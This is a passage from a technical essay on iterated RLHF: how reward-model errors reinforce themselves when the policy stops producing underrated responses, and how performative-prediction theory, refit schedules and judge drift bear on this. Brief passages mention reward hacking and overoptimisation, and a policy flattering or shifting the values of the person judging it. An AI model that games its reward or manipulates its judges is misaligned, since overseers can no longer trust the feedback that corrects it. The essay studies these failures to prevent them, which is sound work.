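Replacing the reference policy lowers the odds further. If the developer trains at $\beta = 0.25$, uses the result as the new reference, and trains again before refitting the reward model, the odds fall to $e^{-8}$. A batch of 1,000 pairs then contains fewer than one revealing pair on average.

### Overrated and underrated responses

Underestimates tend to last longer than overestimates, as an example with two slot machines shows. One machine pays 0.5 on average and the other pays 0.7, and a gambler always plays the one with the higher estimated payout. If she overestimates the worse machine at 0.9, she plays it, its estimate falls towards 0.5, and she switches. If she underestimates the better machine at 0.4, she keeps playing the other one, whose estimate settles at 0.5, so she never gets the results that would correct her mistake.

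Preference learning makes overrated responses harder to correct. A gambler sees a payout, but a judge only says which of two responses is better. Once the chatbot almost always guesses, nearly every pair compares one guess with another, and no number of those comparisons can show that guesses in general are overrated. The judge's answers correct an overrated response only while the policy still produces something better to compare it with.

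A reward model can predict held-out comparisons accurately and still mislead the policy trained on it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot behaviour, labelled using each task's true reward. In one task, a robot arm had to feed a person. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. It predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. That policy succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

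Tien and colleagues then ran the full loop for 50 rounds. In each round, they sampled ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original runs, and trained the reward model and policy further. The reward model still had very low test error, but the policy still performed badly. Avoidance is an unlikely explanation because the original runs came from an expert policy with varying amounts of noise, so the comparisons always included good behaviour. Each correction may have sent the policy towards another overrated behaviour, but the experiment, which the researchers call preliminary, did not isolate the cause.

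### Earlier versions in control theory and economics

Control theorists described this problem decades before anyone fitted a reward to preferences. Feldbaum pointed out in 1960 that a controller of an unknown system must both regulate the system and disturb it enough to learn how it works (recounted in Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020, *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*). As the controller settles on one way of acting, it stops learning what other actions would do.

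In *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) analysed a controller that doesn't know the system's transition probabilities, meaning how likely each state is to follow from the current state and action. At every step, the controller picks the candidate model that makes the observed history most probable, then acts as it would if that model were true. They proved that the estimate converges to a model that correctly predicts the transitions under the controller's own final behaviour, but this model can be wrong about every action the controller has stopped taking.

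The error also has a direction, which Kumar and Becker noticed in 1982. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the argument. Let $J(\theta,\pi)$ be the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\theta$ is true, and $J^\star(\theta)$ the best that any policy could achieve under $\theta$. Write $\theta^*$ for the model on which the estimates settle, $\pi^*$ for the policy that is optimal under it, and $p$ for the truth. Then

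$$J^\star(\theta^*) = J(\theta^*,\pi^*) = J(p,\pi^*) \le J^\star(p)$$

The first equality holds because $\pi^*$ is optimal for $\theta^*$. The second holds because $\theta^*$ correctly predicts everything that happens under $\pi^*$. The inequality holds because $\pi^*$ may not be the best policy in reality. So the final model can underestimate the achievable reward but can't overestimate it, just as the gambler can get stuck on a pessimistic estimate but not on an optimistic one. To correct this, Kumar and Becker biased the estimate towards models that predict a higher reward.

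Mandl showed in 1974 that the problem disappears if every pair of candidate models makes different predictions for every action in every state, because any behaviour then provides evidence that separates them. Mete and colleagues call this condition restrictive and note that the two slot machines violate it, since playing one gives no information about the other. Language models violate it at least as badly when comparisons of guesses provide none about clarifying questions.

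Unlike RLHF policies with a KL penalty, these controllers always take the action that looks best, so they can stop trying an action entirely. A policy with a KL penalty gives a nonzero probability to every response the reference policy could produce, so unlimited comparisons would eventually correct the error, though at $\beta = 0.1$ this would take a long time.

*Optimistic World Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in reinforcement learning agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. The model and the policy can settle on a self-consistent but suboptimal pair. In RLHF, the equivalent is a policy for which $G(F(\pi)) = \pi$ even though the reward is wrong.

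*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes an economic version of this problem with several decision-makers. Each player responds as well as possible to beliefs about the others, and those beliefs need to be correct only about situations that actually come up. For example, an employee who wrongly believes that her employer would refuse her a raise never asks for one. Her belief lasts because nothing in her employer's everyday behavior contradicts it. The reward model's low score for clarifying questions lasts for the same reason, except that the mistaken estimate is in the reward model and the policy avoids the questions.

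### When a learner changes its own data

Casper and colleagues borrowed the term "auto-induced distributional shift" from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), who coined it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* for any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They didn't consider all such shifts bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions, for example, changes its future data by preventing crashes, as intended. They worried about learners that improve their scores by making their tasks easier, such as a news recommender that drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

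They built small tests in which a learner could gain this way but wasn't supposed to. One was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the immediate reward by half a point and raised the next round's reward by a full point. The training objective counted only the immediate reward, so the agent should always have defected, and simple learning algorithms did. Adding population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest, often produced cooperation when the population was large. The objective was the same, but selection among learners favoured those whose past moves had set up good rewards.

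One control experiment comes close to a self-reinforcing error. Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, without population-based training. The agent mostly repeated its previous move, so its estimates mostly averaged the payoffs for cooperating after it had cooperated (0) and defecting after it had defected (−0.5). This could make cooperating look about as good as defecting, although defecting always pays half a point more in the current round. The agent's habit of repeating moves kept the estimates wrong, even though it chose at random 10% of the time.

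Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which readers grew more interested in topics they saw and gradually left a service that didn't suit them. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The simulation made some shift inevitable, so the experiment shows only that the choice of training method can make it faster or larger. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the small tests, except with some small populations, but not in the recommender.

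These experiments show that a learner can distort its own data in ways its stated objective does not suggest, although none of them involved a reward fitted to comparisons. A reward error needs even less to reinforce itself. Low-scoring responses only have to become rare, whether or not the error benefits the policy or raises its score.

### When an unseen error does no harm

An error in the reward model may not matter if it concerns a response that the policy never produces, because many of these responses are ones the policy should avoid anyway. Suppose the true reward of gibberish is 2 below that of a sensible answer, and the reward model puts it 5 below. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, the correct score would give gibberish a probability of about two in a billion. The wrong score makes that probability even smaller, so paying judges to correct it would be a waste.

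The argument fails when the avoided response is better than what the policy produces. In the chatbot example, a policy trained on a correct reward would almost always ask a clarifying question, and the judge would prefer its responses to the stuck policy's about 73% of the time. A developer could notice the problem by comparing the stuck policy with the reference policy, which would win about 62% of the time. This comparison would be much less useful if clarifying questions made up only 1% of the reference policy's responses. The reference policy would then win about 50.2% of the time, which looks like a tie, although the possible improvement is as large as before.

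The reward model can also fail when a developer reuses it to train a different policy or to choose the best of many samples from another model. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which learned reward models failed to train new agents from scratch. This could happen because the reward is accurate mainly for behavior that the original policy produced during training, although other faults in the reward could have the same effect.

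*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) traces two problems in economics to false beliefs about situations that haven't come up, with different consequences. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the false belief persists because nobody tests it. The Lucas critique, which says that relationships estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, concerns a government that acts on a false belief. Reward models can go wrong in both ways. Responses that the reward model underrates stay untried, so the error isn't corrected, while the next policy trained on the reward is drawn to responses it overrates.

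### Bringing the missing responses back

Several remedies change which responses reach the judge without modifying the reward model's loss. The simplest is to use a larger $\beta$, which keeps the policy varied. The policy that supplies the comparisons doesn't have to be the one that users see. A developer who wants to deploy a policy trained at $\beta = 0.1$ could collect comparisons from one trained at $\beta = 0.2$. In the chatbot example, this would give about 13 revealing pairs per 1,000, up from 0.09.

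Reinforcement learning tends to reduce the diversity of a language model's outputs, and Casper and colleagues (2023) cite several studies in which it did so. They add that the loss can be an improvement. For example, a model that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times and "no" once. General measures of diversity can also miss the problem, because a thousand differently worded guesses would score well even if they included no clarifying question. It would be more useful to measure how often each round's comparisons contrast the responses on which the reward model might be wrong, and how quickly that frequency falls from round to round.

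Another remedy is to reward the policy for trying responses that the reward model is unsure about. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) trained three reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting weights and different batches. The policy's reward was the average of their scores plus a bonus proportional to the standard deviation among them. The bonus shrank during training, so the reward gradually approached the average alone.

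In the chatbot example, suppose that three reward models all give guesses the same score. The first scores clarifying questions 2 lower than guesses, the second scores them 1 lower, and the third scores them the same. The average gap is still 1, but the standard deviation of the models' scores for clarifying questions is about 0.82. Adding this standard deviation to the average reward as a bonus, at full weight, reduces the gap to 0.18. At $\beta = 0.1$, the number of revealing pairs in 1,000 then rises from 0.09 to about 237. If all three models score clarifying questions exactly 1 lower, the bonus is zero and the gap stays at 1. Reward models trained on the same four unlucky comparisons could easily all make the same error.

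Liang and colleagues tested the bonus on simulated robot arms, with a scripted teacher in place of human judges. Average success rates rose or stayed level. With 5,000 comparisons, for example, success at unlocking a door rose from 66% to 80%. But each average covers only five runs, and the runs varied widely. On a task where the arm had to sweep an object into a hole, average success rose from 80% to 100%, and the starting average had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Four complete successes and one complete failure would give those starting figures, so the whole gain could come from one run. The results are encouraging for robot control, but they don't show whether such a bonus would lead a language model to produce more of a kind of answer that the reward model underrates.

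A more direct remedy is to collect comparisons that include responses the current policy rarely produces. If one response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, about 500 pairs in 1,000 will compare a clarifying question with a guess, even at $\beta = 0.1$, because the reference policy still asks clarifying questions however much training has changed the current policy. If the reference policy asked them only 1% of the time, about 10 pairs in 1,000 would make this comparison, still roughly 10,000 times the 0.0009 expected when both responses come from the stuck policy. For responses that the reference policy almost never produces, developers need another source, such as human writers, other models, or prompts that request a different approach. Selecting the most uncertain pairs from the current policy's own samples can't help if the missing response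 isn't among them.

When the reward model is misspecified, the old responses in mixed pairs pull the fit away from what the policy now writes, whereas importance weighting is meant to pull it closer. Each old response that guards against a self-reinforcing error may therefore make the reward a little less accurate on the policy's current output.

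## Training a policy on a reward that keeps changing

Refitting the reward model on new comparisons changes the scores on which the policy continues training. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward for a given response stays the same, and standard supervised learning assumes that training examples keep coming from one distribution. The loop breaks both assumptions, because each refit changes the rewards for the policy's responses, and each stretch of policy training changes which responses the reward model has to score.

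### What goes out of date when the reward changes

Off-policy algorithms store each transition (state, action, next state and reward) in a replay buffer and learn from it many times. After a few refits, the buffer contains rewards from several different reward models. This causes problems even if the refits don't change how the model predicts the judge will choose. Comparisons between equally long clips determine rewards only up to an additive constant, so a new reward model might score every step 0.5 higher than the old one. An action recorded before the refit then looks 0.5 worse than the same action recorded after it.

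Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem of outdated rewards by using on-policy algorithms, which discard experience soon after using it and so need much more of it. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) instead kept a buffer of past experience and rescored every stored step whenever the reward model changed, which takes computation but no new judgements. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 comparisons judged by a scripted teacher. Averaged over ten runs, relabelling clearly improved the robot's performance. The full method, which also let the robot explore before any feedback arrived, matched an agent trained on the true reward.

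Relabelling doesn't correct the value estimates, which predict the total future reward from each state. They adjust slowly because each estimate is computed from the estimates for later states. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising the reward of every step by 1 should raise every value by 100, but the first full pass of updates raises them by only 1, and getting halfway takes 69 passes. In PPO for language models, the value function predicts the reward for a response, and training reinforces responses that score above the prediction. If a refit raises all scores by 0.5, even mediocre responses score above the prediction until the value function adjusts. Some newer algorithms avoid this by comparing several fresh responses to the same prompt, so a constant shift cancels.

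The optimiser also carries over gradients from earlier versions of the reward. Adam, the usual choice, moves the policy along a running average of recent gradients. With the common decay rate of 0.9, if refitting the reward model exactly reverses a steady gradient, the average still points in the old direction for six more updates. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) reports a policy whose performance kept changing because of leftover momentum. In a run of thousands of updates, this delay hardly matters unless the reward changes often, such as every ten updates.

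The KL reference can preserve reward errors long after later reward models have corrected them. If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, the effects of all the rewards add up. For example, if the first reward model overrates a response and the second scores it correctly, the policy still overproduces that response by the same amount, because the second model adds no new error but doesn't undo the old one. With a fixed reference, the optimal policy depends only on the latest reward.

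Experiments suggest that early mistakes persist. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold reward model as the judge. Restarting each round from the original policy was robust but limited how far training could go, while methods that built on later policies often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compromise by using a moving average of the policy's past parameters as the reference, so the reference follows the policy with a delay.

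### When repeated refitting settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of models that change their own future data. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Retraining on the new data changes the model, which changes the data again.

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from deploying it. In preference learning, $\theta$ describes the reward model, and $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of comparisons that the judge produces on the outputs of the policy trained on that reward. Refitting then means

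$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one comparison $z$. The data have sensitivity $\varepsilon$ if changing the parameters by some distance never moves the distribution by more than $\varepsilon$ times that distance:

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

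Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\, \ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_O = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

A performatively stable model $\theta_S$ has the lowest loss of any model on the data that $\theta_S$ causes, so refitting on that data returns $\theta_S$. A performatively optimal model $\theta_O$ has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it would itself cause.

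Performative optimality can be the wrong goal for a reward model. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common under the reference policy, the true reward gap between them is 3, and $\beta = 1$. The true reward is stable, and a policy trained on it gives bad answers 5% of the time. If a reward model puts the gap at only 1.2, its policy gives bad answers 23% of the time. More comparisons are then between a good answer and a bad one, and the judge's choice in these is easy to predict. The average loss falls from 0.65 to 0.56, about the lowest possible for any gap, but the judge would prefer the policy trained on the true reward.

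Whether refitting reaches a stable point depends on $\varepsilon$ and on two properties of the loss. Let $c$ be its minimum curvature in the parameters, and let $s$ be the most that its gradient can change per unit change in the parameters or the data. Changing $\theta$ by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the gradient by at most $\varepsilon s$. A loss with curvature $c$ can absorb that change by moving its minimum by at most $\varepsilon s/c$. If

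$$\varepsilon < \frac{c}{s}$$

each refit therefore changes the model by less than the one before, and the sequence converges to a single stable point. Perdomo and colleagues also show that convergence can fail if any one of these conditions does not hold.

### One parameter that converges or diverges

Suppose the ideal answer has 600 words and the true reward is $-0.075(\ell-6)^2$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length in hundreds of words. The reward model can only give a fixed bonus $\theta$ per hundred words. The lengths of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 500 words and a standard deviation of 100.

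If the current policy's average length is $m_t$, the best-fitting bonus is about $0.15\,(6-m_t)$. Training on a bonus of $\theta$ shifts the average length to $5 + \theta/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. One turn of the loop is then

$$m_{t+1} = 5 + \frac{0.15}{\beta}\,(6-m_t)$$

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by $-0.15/\beta$, so the loop converges if $\beta$ is above 0.15 and swings more widely each round if it is below. The KL penalty controls how strongly the average length responds to the bonus, with each unit of bonus moving the average by $1/\beta$.

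| Round | $\beta=0.3$ | $\beta=0.1$, newest comparisons only | $\beta=0.1$, all comparisons so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 words | 500 words | 500 words |
| 1 | 550 | 650 | 650 |
| 2 | 525 | 425 | 538 |
| 3 | 538 | 763 | 556 |
| 4 | 531 | 256 | 559 |
| 5 | 534 | 1,016 | 559 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy has a stable point at 560 words, but refitting the reward model on only the newest comparisons moves the policy away from it. When answers are too short, the bonus grows and the next policy's answers are too long. Unlike the cycle among A, B and C, this failure occurs with a judge whose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. However, the reward model here is too simple to represent those preferences.

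The last column uses the same penalty but keeps every comparison, with the same number from each round. The bonus then depends on the average of all past lengths, which changes less from round to round, and the loop settles. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that reusing data from earlier rounds makes convergence possible for a broader class of problems. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports that fresh or accumulated real data has a similar stabilising effect when language models are retrained.

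Keeping all comparisons also gave by far the best results in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Some of the gain probably came from having more data, since by the fourth round the reward model had four times as many comparisons as one trained only on the latest batch. They also tried mixing old and new comparisons in a dataset of fixed size. Combining this with starting from the latest policy gave the worst results, though the starting policy may partly explain this.

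### From predictions to policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to an agent whose policy changes the rewards and the transitions between states. A stable policy is the best response to the environment it produces, which in preference learning means $G(F(\pi)) = \pi$. An optimal policy earns the highest reward after the environment has responded to it.

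Their example has one state and two actions. If the agent plays $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. Always playing $b$ is stable and gives an average reward of $\tfrac12$ per step. Playing $a$ a quarter of the time raises the average to $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$, because occasional use of $a$ increases the reward for $b$. Repeated retraining can't find this policy, since at every step the reward for $b$ is at least as high as the reward for $a$.

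To guarantee convergence, Mandal and colleagues penalise the squared size of the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The weight $\lambda$ on this penalty must satisfy

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions. With ten states, $\gamma = 0.9$, fixed transitions and $\varepsilon_r = 0.01$, $\lambda$ has to be about 76,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can earn at most 10 in total, while with two actions per state the penalty is at least 190,000. The policy that the theorem guarantees would almost ignore its reward. Convergence may well occur with much weaker penalties, but this theorem does not promise it.

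Neural reward models break the assumptions of both theories. The comparison loss has no positive minimum curvature, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves it unchanged. The loss is also nearly flat along differences between responses that the comparisons rarely test, so the condition for convergence becomes harder to meet as the policy's responses become less varied during training. A penalty on large weights restores some curvature but distorts the reward.

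Sensitivity is even harder to guarantee. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters, which helps because networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. But when $\beta$ is small, even a small change in predicted reward can change the policy sharply. Perdomo and colleagues also require that the same model always lead to the same data. This fails when a developer continues training from the latest policy, because the same reward model will produce different policies from different starting points.

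Recent work makes fewer assumptions but gives weaker guarantees. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that stability can be achieved for mixtures of models, no matter how the data change in response to the deployed model. The developer deploys a mixture by picking a model from it at random each time, and the mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the resulting data. Each model in a stable mixture may still be unstable by itself. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also avoids continuity assumptions and needs exponentially fewer deployments.

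### How often to refit

Casper and colleagues warned that refitting too rarely lets the policy move to outputs where the reward model is no longer accurate, and that refitting too often wastes labels. Fitting ten separate reward models to 1,000 comparisons each gives standard errors about three times as large as fitting one to all 10,000. Keeping the old comparisons reduces these errors, but every refit still makes the value estimates out of date. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the same choice for predictive models, where deploying after every new sample can cause enough distribution shift to hamper convergence.

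The best schedule also depends on whether the developer wants a good policy or a reward model that can train other policies. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the policy trained between rounds of labelling, so that total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. More training gave a better policy. But when they froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch, the new policy did worse the longer the original had trained.

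When training ran long, nearly all the comparisons involved high-reward behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned too little about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy must learn first. They did not see the same effect in small environments with finitely many states, and they warn that it may not carry over to larger problems. In one of those small environments, a single reward model often misled new policies, but averaging five reward models removed the failures.

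Later results were more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human preferences to correct existing reward functions, then trained new policies on the corrected versions. These policies performed nearly optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But the glucose-monitoring policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the repair process had used. A reward model that is accurate enough for one length of training can therefore fail at a longer one.

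Asghari and colleagues tested three training schedules on a 9-billion-parameter language model, using up to 200,000 comparisons. Offline training fitted the reward model once. Periodic training retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points after every 25,600 comparisons, using all the data so far. Online training updated both models after every 64 comparisons. They write that shorter periods improve the policy but that starting again each time comes to require too much computation, so their online method continues from the current models.

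Frequent updates alone did not work well. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, and lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint reduced performance. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Without it, each update discourages the predicted loser of a pair as strongly as it encourages the winner, which may shift probability towards responses that nobody has judged. Their full algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. It also selected informative pairs, so the tenfold reduction doesn't isolate the effect of the update schedule. A larger reward model judged the pairs, and its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cyclic preferences.

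A developer can also refit the reward model when performance starts to fall. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models to write short stories and research plans. Their expert judge was a stronger language model, which gave written feedback and scores instead of choosing between pairs. For reward models that learned from examples or instructions in their prompts, they checked 100 outputs after every 50 training steps and refreshed the reward model if the expert's scores had fallen significantly. Overoptimisation began within a few hundred steps, at a point that varied between runs, and was hard to reverse. Checking for it and choosing between candidate reward models used most of the expert's judgements.

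Updating worked better for fine-tuned reward models than for prompt-based ones. Ye and Benton updated the fine-tuned models at fixed intervals, such as every few hundred steps, and found that any reasonable interval worked. On research plans, this matched the results of training directly on the expert's scores while using a tenth as many expert judgements. The prompt-based reward models for stories improved little after their first update, and updating them usually didn't restore their original agreement with the expert. How well a reward model learns from new feedback may therefore matter more than the exact schedule. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gains from further rounds shrank after the third for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

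### A settled loop can still be wrong

A developer can tell that a loop has settled when refits stop changing the policy. In the length example with $\beta = 0.3$, the final reward model wrongly gives a bonus for extra length even above 600 words. Yet the policy averages 533 words, exactly what the true reward would have produced with the same KL penalty, because the reward model is accurate enough at the lengths the policy produces.

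The chatbot that guesses instead of asking clarifying questions has also settled for practical purposes, with a worse result. It is not at a stable point in the exact theory, which allows unlimited comparisons. But the finite-data guarantee from Perdomo and colleagues requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, and no developer could collect nearly that many for text.

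Performative prediction theory bounds the distance between stable and optimal models, and the bound is proportional to the sensitivity divided by the curvature. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) warns that stable points can be poor substitutes for optimal ones when nobody can bound the sensitivity in advance. With a neural reward model, the sensitivity usually can't be bounded in advance.

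Training a new policy from scratch on the same reward model, as McKinney and colleagues did, can show that the reward model works only for the policy it was trained with. This test would miss the chatbot's error, because the new policy would learn to guess too.

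## New human judgements on the current policy's outputs

The most direct way to correct a reward model is to ask people to compare pairs of the current policy's outputs. This can look circular, since the reward model is supposed to evaluate the same policy that produces the outputs it is trained on. The argument for doing it assumes that people make every judgement, that their judgement of a given pair doesn't depend on which policy produced it, and that the pairs cover what the next policy will do.

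### Why the policy's probabilities drop out

Suppose that in round $t$ the policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to a prompt $x$, and the judge makes a choice $c$. If the choice depends only on the pair and on the judge's true reward, then the probability of the whole record under a candidate reward $r$ is

$$P(\text{record} \mid r) = \prod_{\text{comparisons}} \underbrace{P(x)\,\pi_t(y \mid x)\,\pi_t(y' \mid x)}_{\text{the question}}\;\underbrace{P(c \mid x, y, y', r)}_{\text{the answer}}$$

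The policy $\pi_t$ does depend on the judge's preferences, because its training used the judge's earlier answers. But those answers are already in the record. Given them, the probabilities under $\pi_t$ are known numbers, and trying a different candidate $r$ leaves them unchanged. Taking logs therefore gives

$$\log P(\text{record} \mid r) = \text{constant} + \sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big)$$

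The sum is the ordinary comparison loss over all rounds, with its sign reversed, so a developer can pool the rounds without correcting for which policy wrote each pair.

This works for any way of choosing questions that uses only the prompts, the responses and earlier answers, but not for choosing which answers to keep. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If the developer discards half of the answers that contradict the current reward model, assuming they are probably mistakes, 84% of the remaining answers favour A and the fitted gap rises to 1.69.

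Developers routinely discard some of the data they collect, and Lambert's textbook warns them to expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. Discarding all of a careless annotator's work does little harm, but discarding individual judgements because they disagree with the current reward model carries that model's errors into the next one.

The likelihood argument does not solve two earlier problems. The record may contain almost no evidence about responses that the policy avoids. And if the reward model is misspecified, its best fit still depends on which pairs are common, which is the dependence that importance weighting tries to correct.

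### Where each premise can fail

Many projects use a model instead of people to judge the policy's outputs. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RLHF Workflow* that open-source groups usually can't afford human feedback during training, so they built a preference model from public datasets to approximate human judgements. Where the preference model misjudges new kinds of output, a reward model trained on its new judgements learns the same mistakes.

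The likelihood argument still holds in this case, but the estimated reward is the stand-in's. A developer can measure how often the stand-in agrees with people by paying people to judge a sample of the current policy's pairs. With 500 pairs, the estimate would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. The developer has to repeat the check as the policy changes, because good agreement on the first policy's outputs doesn't guarantee the same on the fourth's.

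The premise that a judgement doesn't depend on which policy wrote the pair is harder to defend. Judges remember what they have read. A policy that writes long answers may tire them, and one that writes fluent answers may raise their standards. If so, the same pair can get different judgements in different rounds, and no single reward function fits both.

Asking judges to compare responses protects against some changes in the judges. A judge who becomes stricter about everything lowers both responses' scores by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. Comparisons don't remove the effect of tiredness. If a judge answers at random 20% of the time, a response that should win 73% of comparisons wins only 68%, and the fitted reward gap falls from 1 to about 0.78. The ranking stays the same, but rewards fitted to judgements from a tired week and a fresh week are on different scales. Comparisons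 also don't cancel a change in what the judge values, and the policy may cause that change by influencing the judge.

Developers can test for drift by repeating pairs from the first round in later sessions without telling the judges. With 400 repeated pairs, if the judges chose the original winner 60% of the time instead of 70%, the drop would be about three standard errors, enough to notice. The model may also flatter the person who writes the prompt. Lambert discusses whether that person should judge the responses, a question inspired by John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO. Using someone else would make long conversations impractical, because each new turn would have to wait for the other judge.

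Coverage fails more predictably, because the comparisons come from the current policy but the reward model will score the next one. Suppose the current policy gives a certain bad response with probability 1 in 1,000, and the reward model overrates it so much that the next policy gives it half the time. The 1,000 comparisons used to train that reward model probably included the response about twice. The next 1,000 will include about 500 pairs that compare it with something else, which is plenty to correct the error. So new judgements correct overrated responses one round late, whereas underrated ones can stay hidden, as the clarifying questions did.

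### Asking about what the policy now does

Even when a developer can choose from a wide range of behaviour, there is a case for concentrating on what the policy does now. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why, in robot control, elaborate methods for picking the most informative comparisons often did little better than picking pairs at random. For example, researchers had chosen pairs for which several reward models gave different predictions.

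Hu and colleagues attribute this to query-policy misalignment, meaning that the selected clips often show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. Clips from early in training stay in the replay buffer and can look informative only because they are strange. The judge's answers then improve the reward model in states that the policy doesn't visit.

They illustrated this with a point that has to travel across a square to a goal, using only eight comparisons of five-step clips. Random selection and selection by disagreement mostly picked clips away from the policy's current path. Choosing recent clips instead led to much faster learning. The resulting reward differed from the true reward, the negative distance to the goal, but it guided the policy better because it discouraged detours more strongly.

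Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound. Let $Q^\pi_r$ be the true value of an action in a state, meaning the discounted total of future rewards under policy $\pi$, and let $\hat Q$ be the estimate that the agent learns from the fitted reward. Averaged over the states and actions $d^\pi$ that the policy visits,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\,\big|Q^\pi_r - \hat Q\big| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

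where $\epsilon$ is the average reward error over those same states and actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ is the error from learning the values imperfectly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to 1 to the value error. Reward errors in places the policy never visits don't appear in the bound. (The proof also needs $d^\pi$ to stay the same from one step to the next, which is only approximately true of most policies.)

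But the bound concerns how well the agent can evaluate its current policy. To improve, the agent also needs accurate value estimates for actions it rarely takes, and a reward model that is accurate on $d^\pi$ can be badly wrong about those. The bound is therefore a good reason to ask most questions about current behaviour, but it doesn't justify asking only about that.

The experiments used simulated robots and a scripted judge, with five runs per task. With 100 comparisons, a walking robot's average score rose from 389 with PEBBLE to 803 with the full method, compared with 949 for an agent trained on the true reward. For a four-legged robot that had to run, the score rose only from 410 to 496, with standard deviations above 110. The full method also trained the policy more heavily on recent experience and cut each comparison into 20 pairs of shorter clips, but changing only the selection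 of clips still gave considerable improvements on three tasks.

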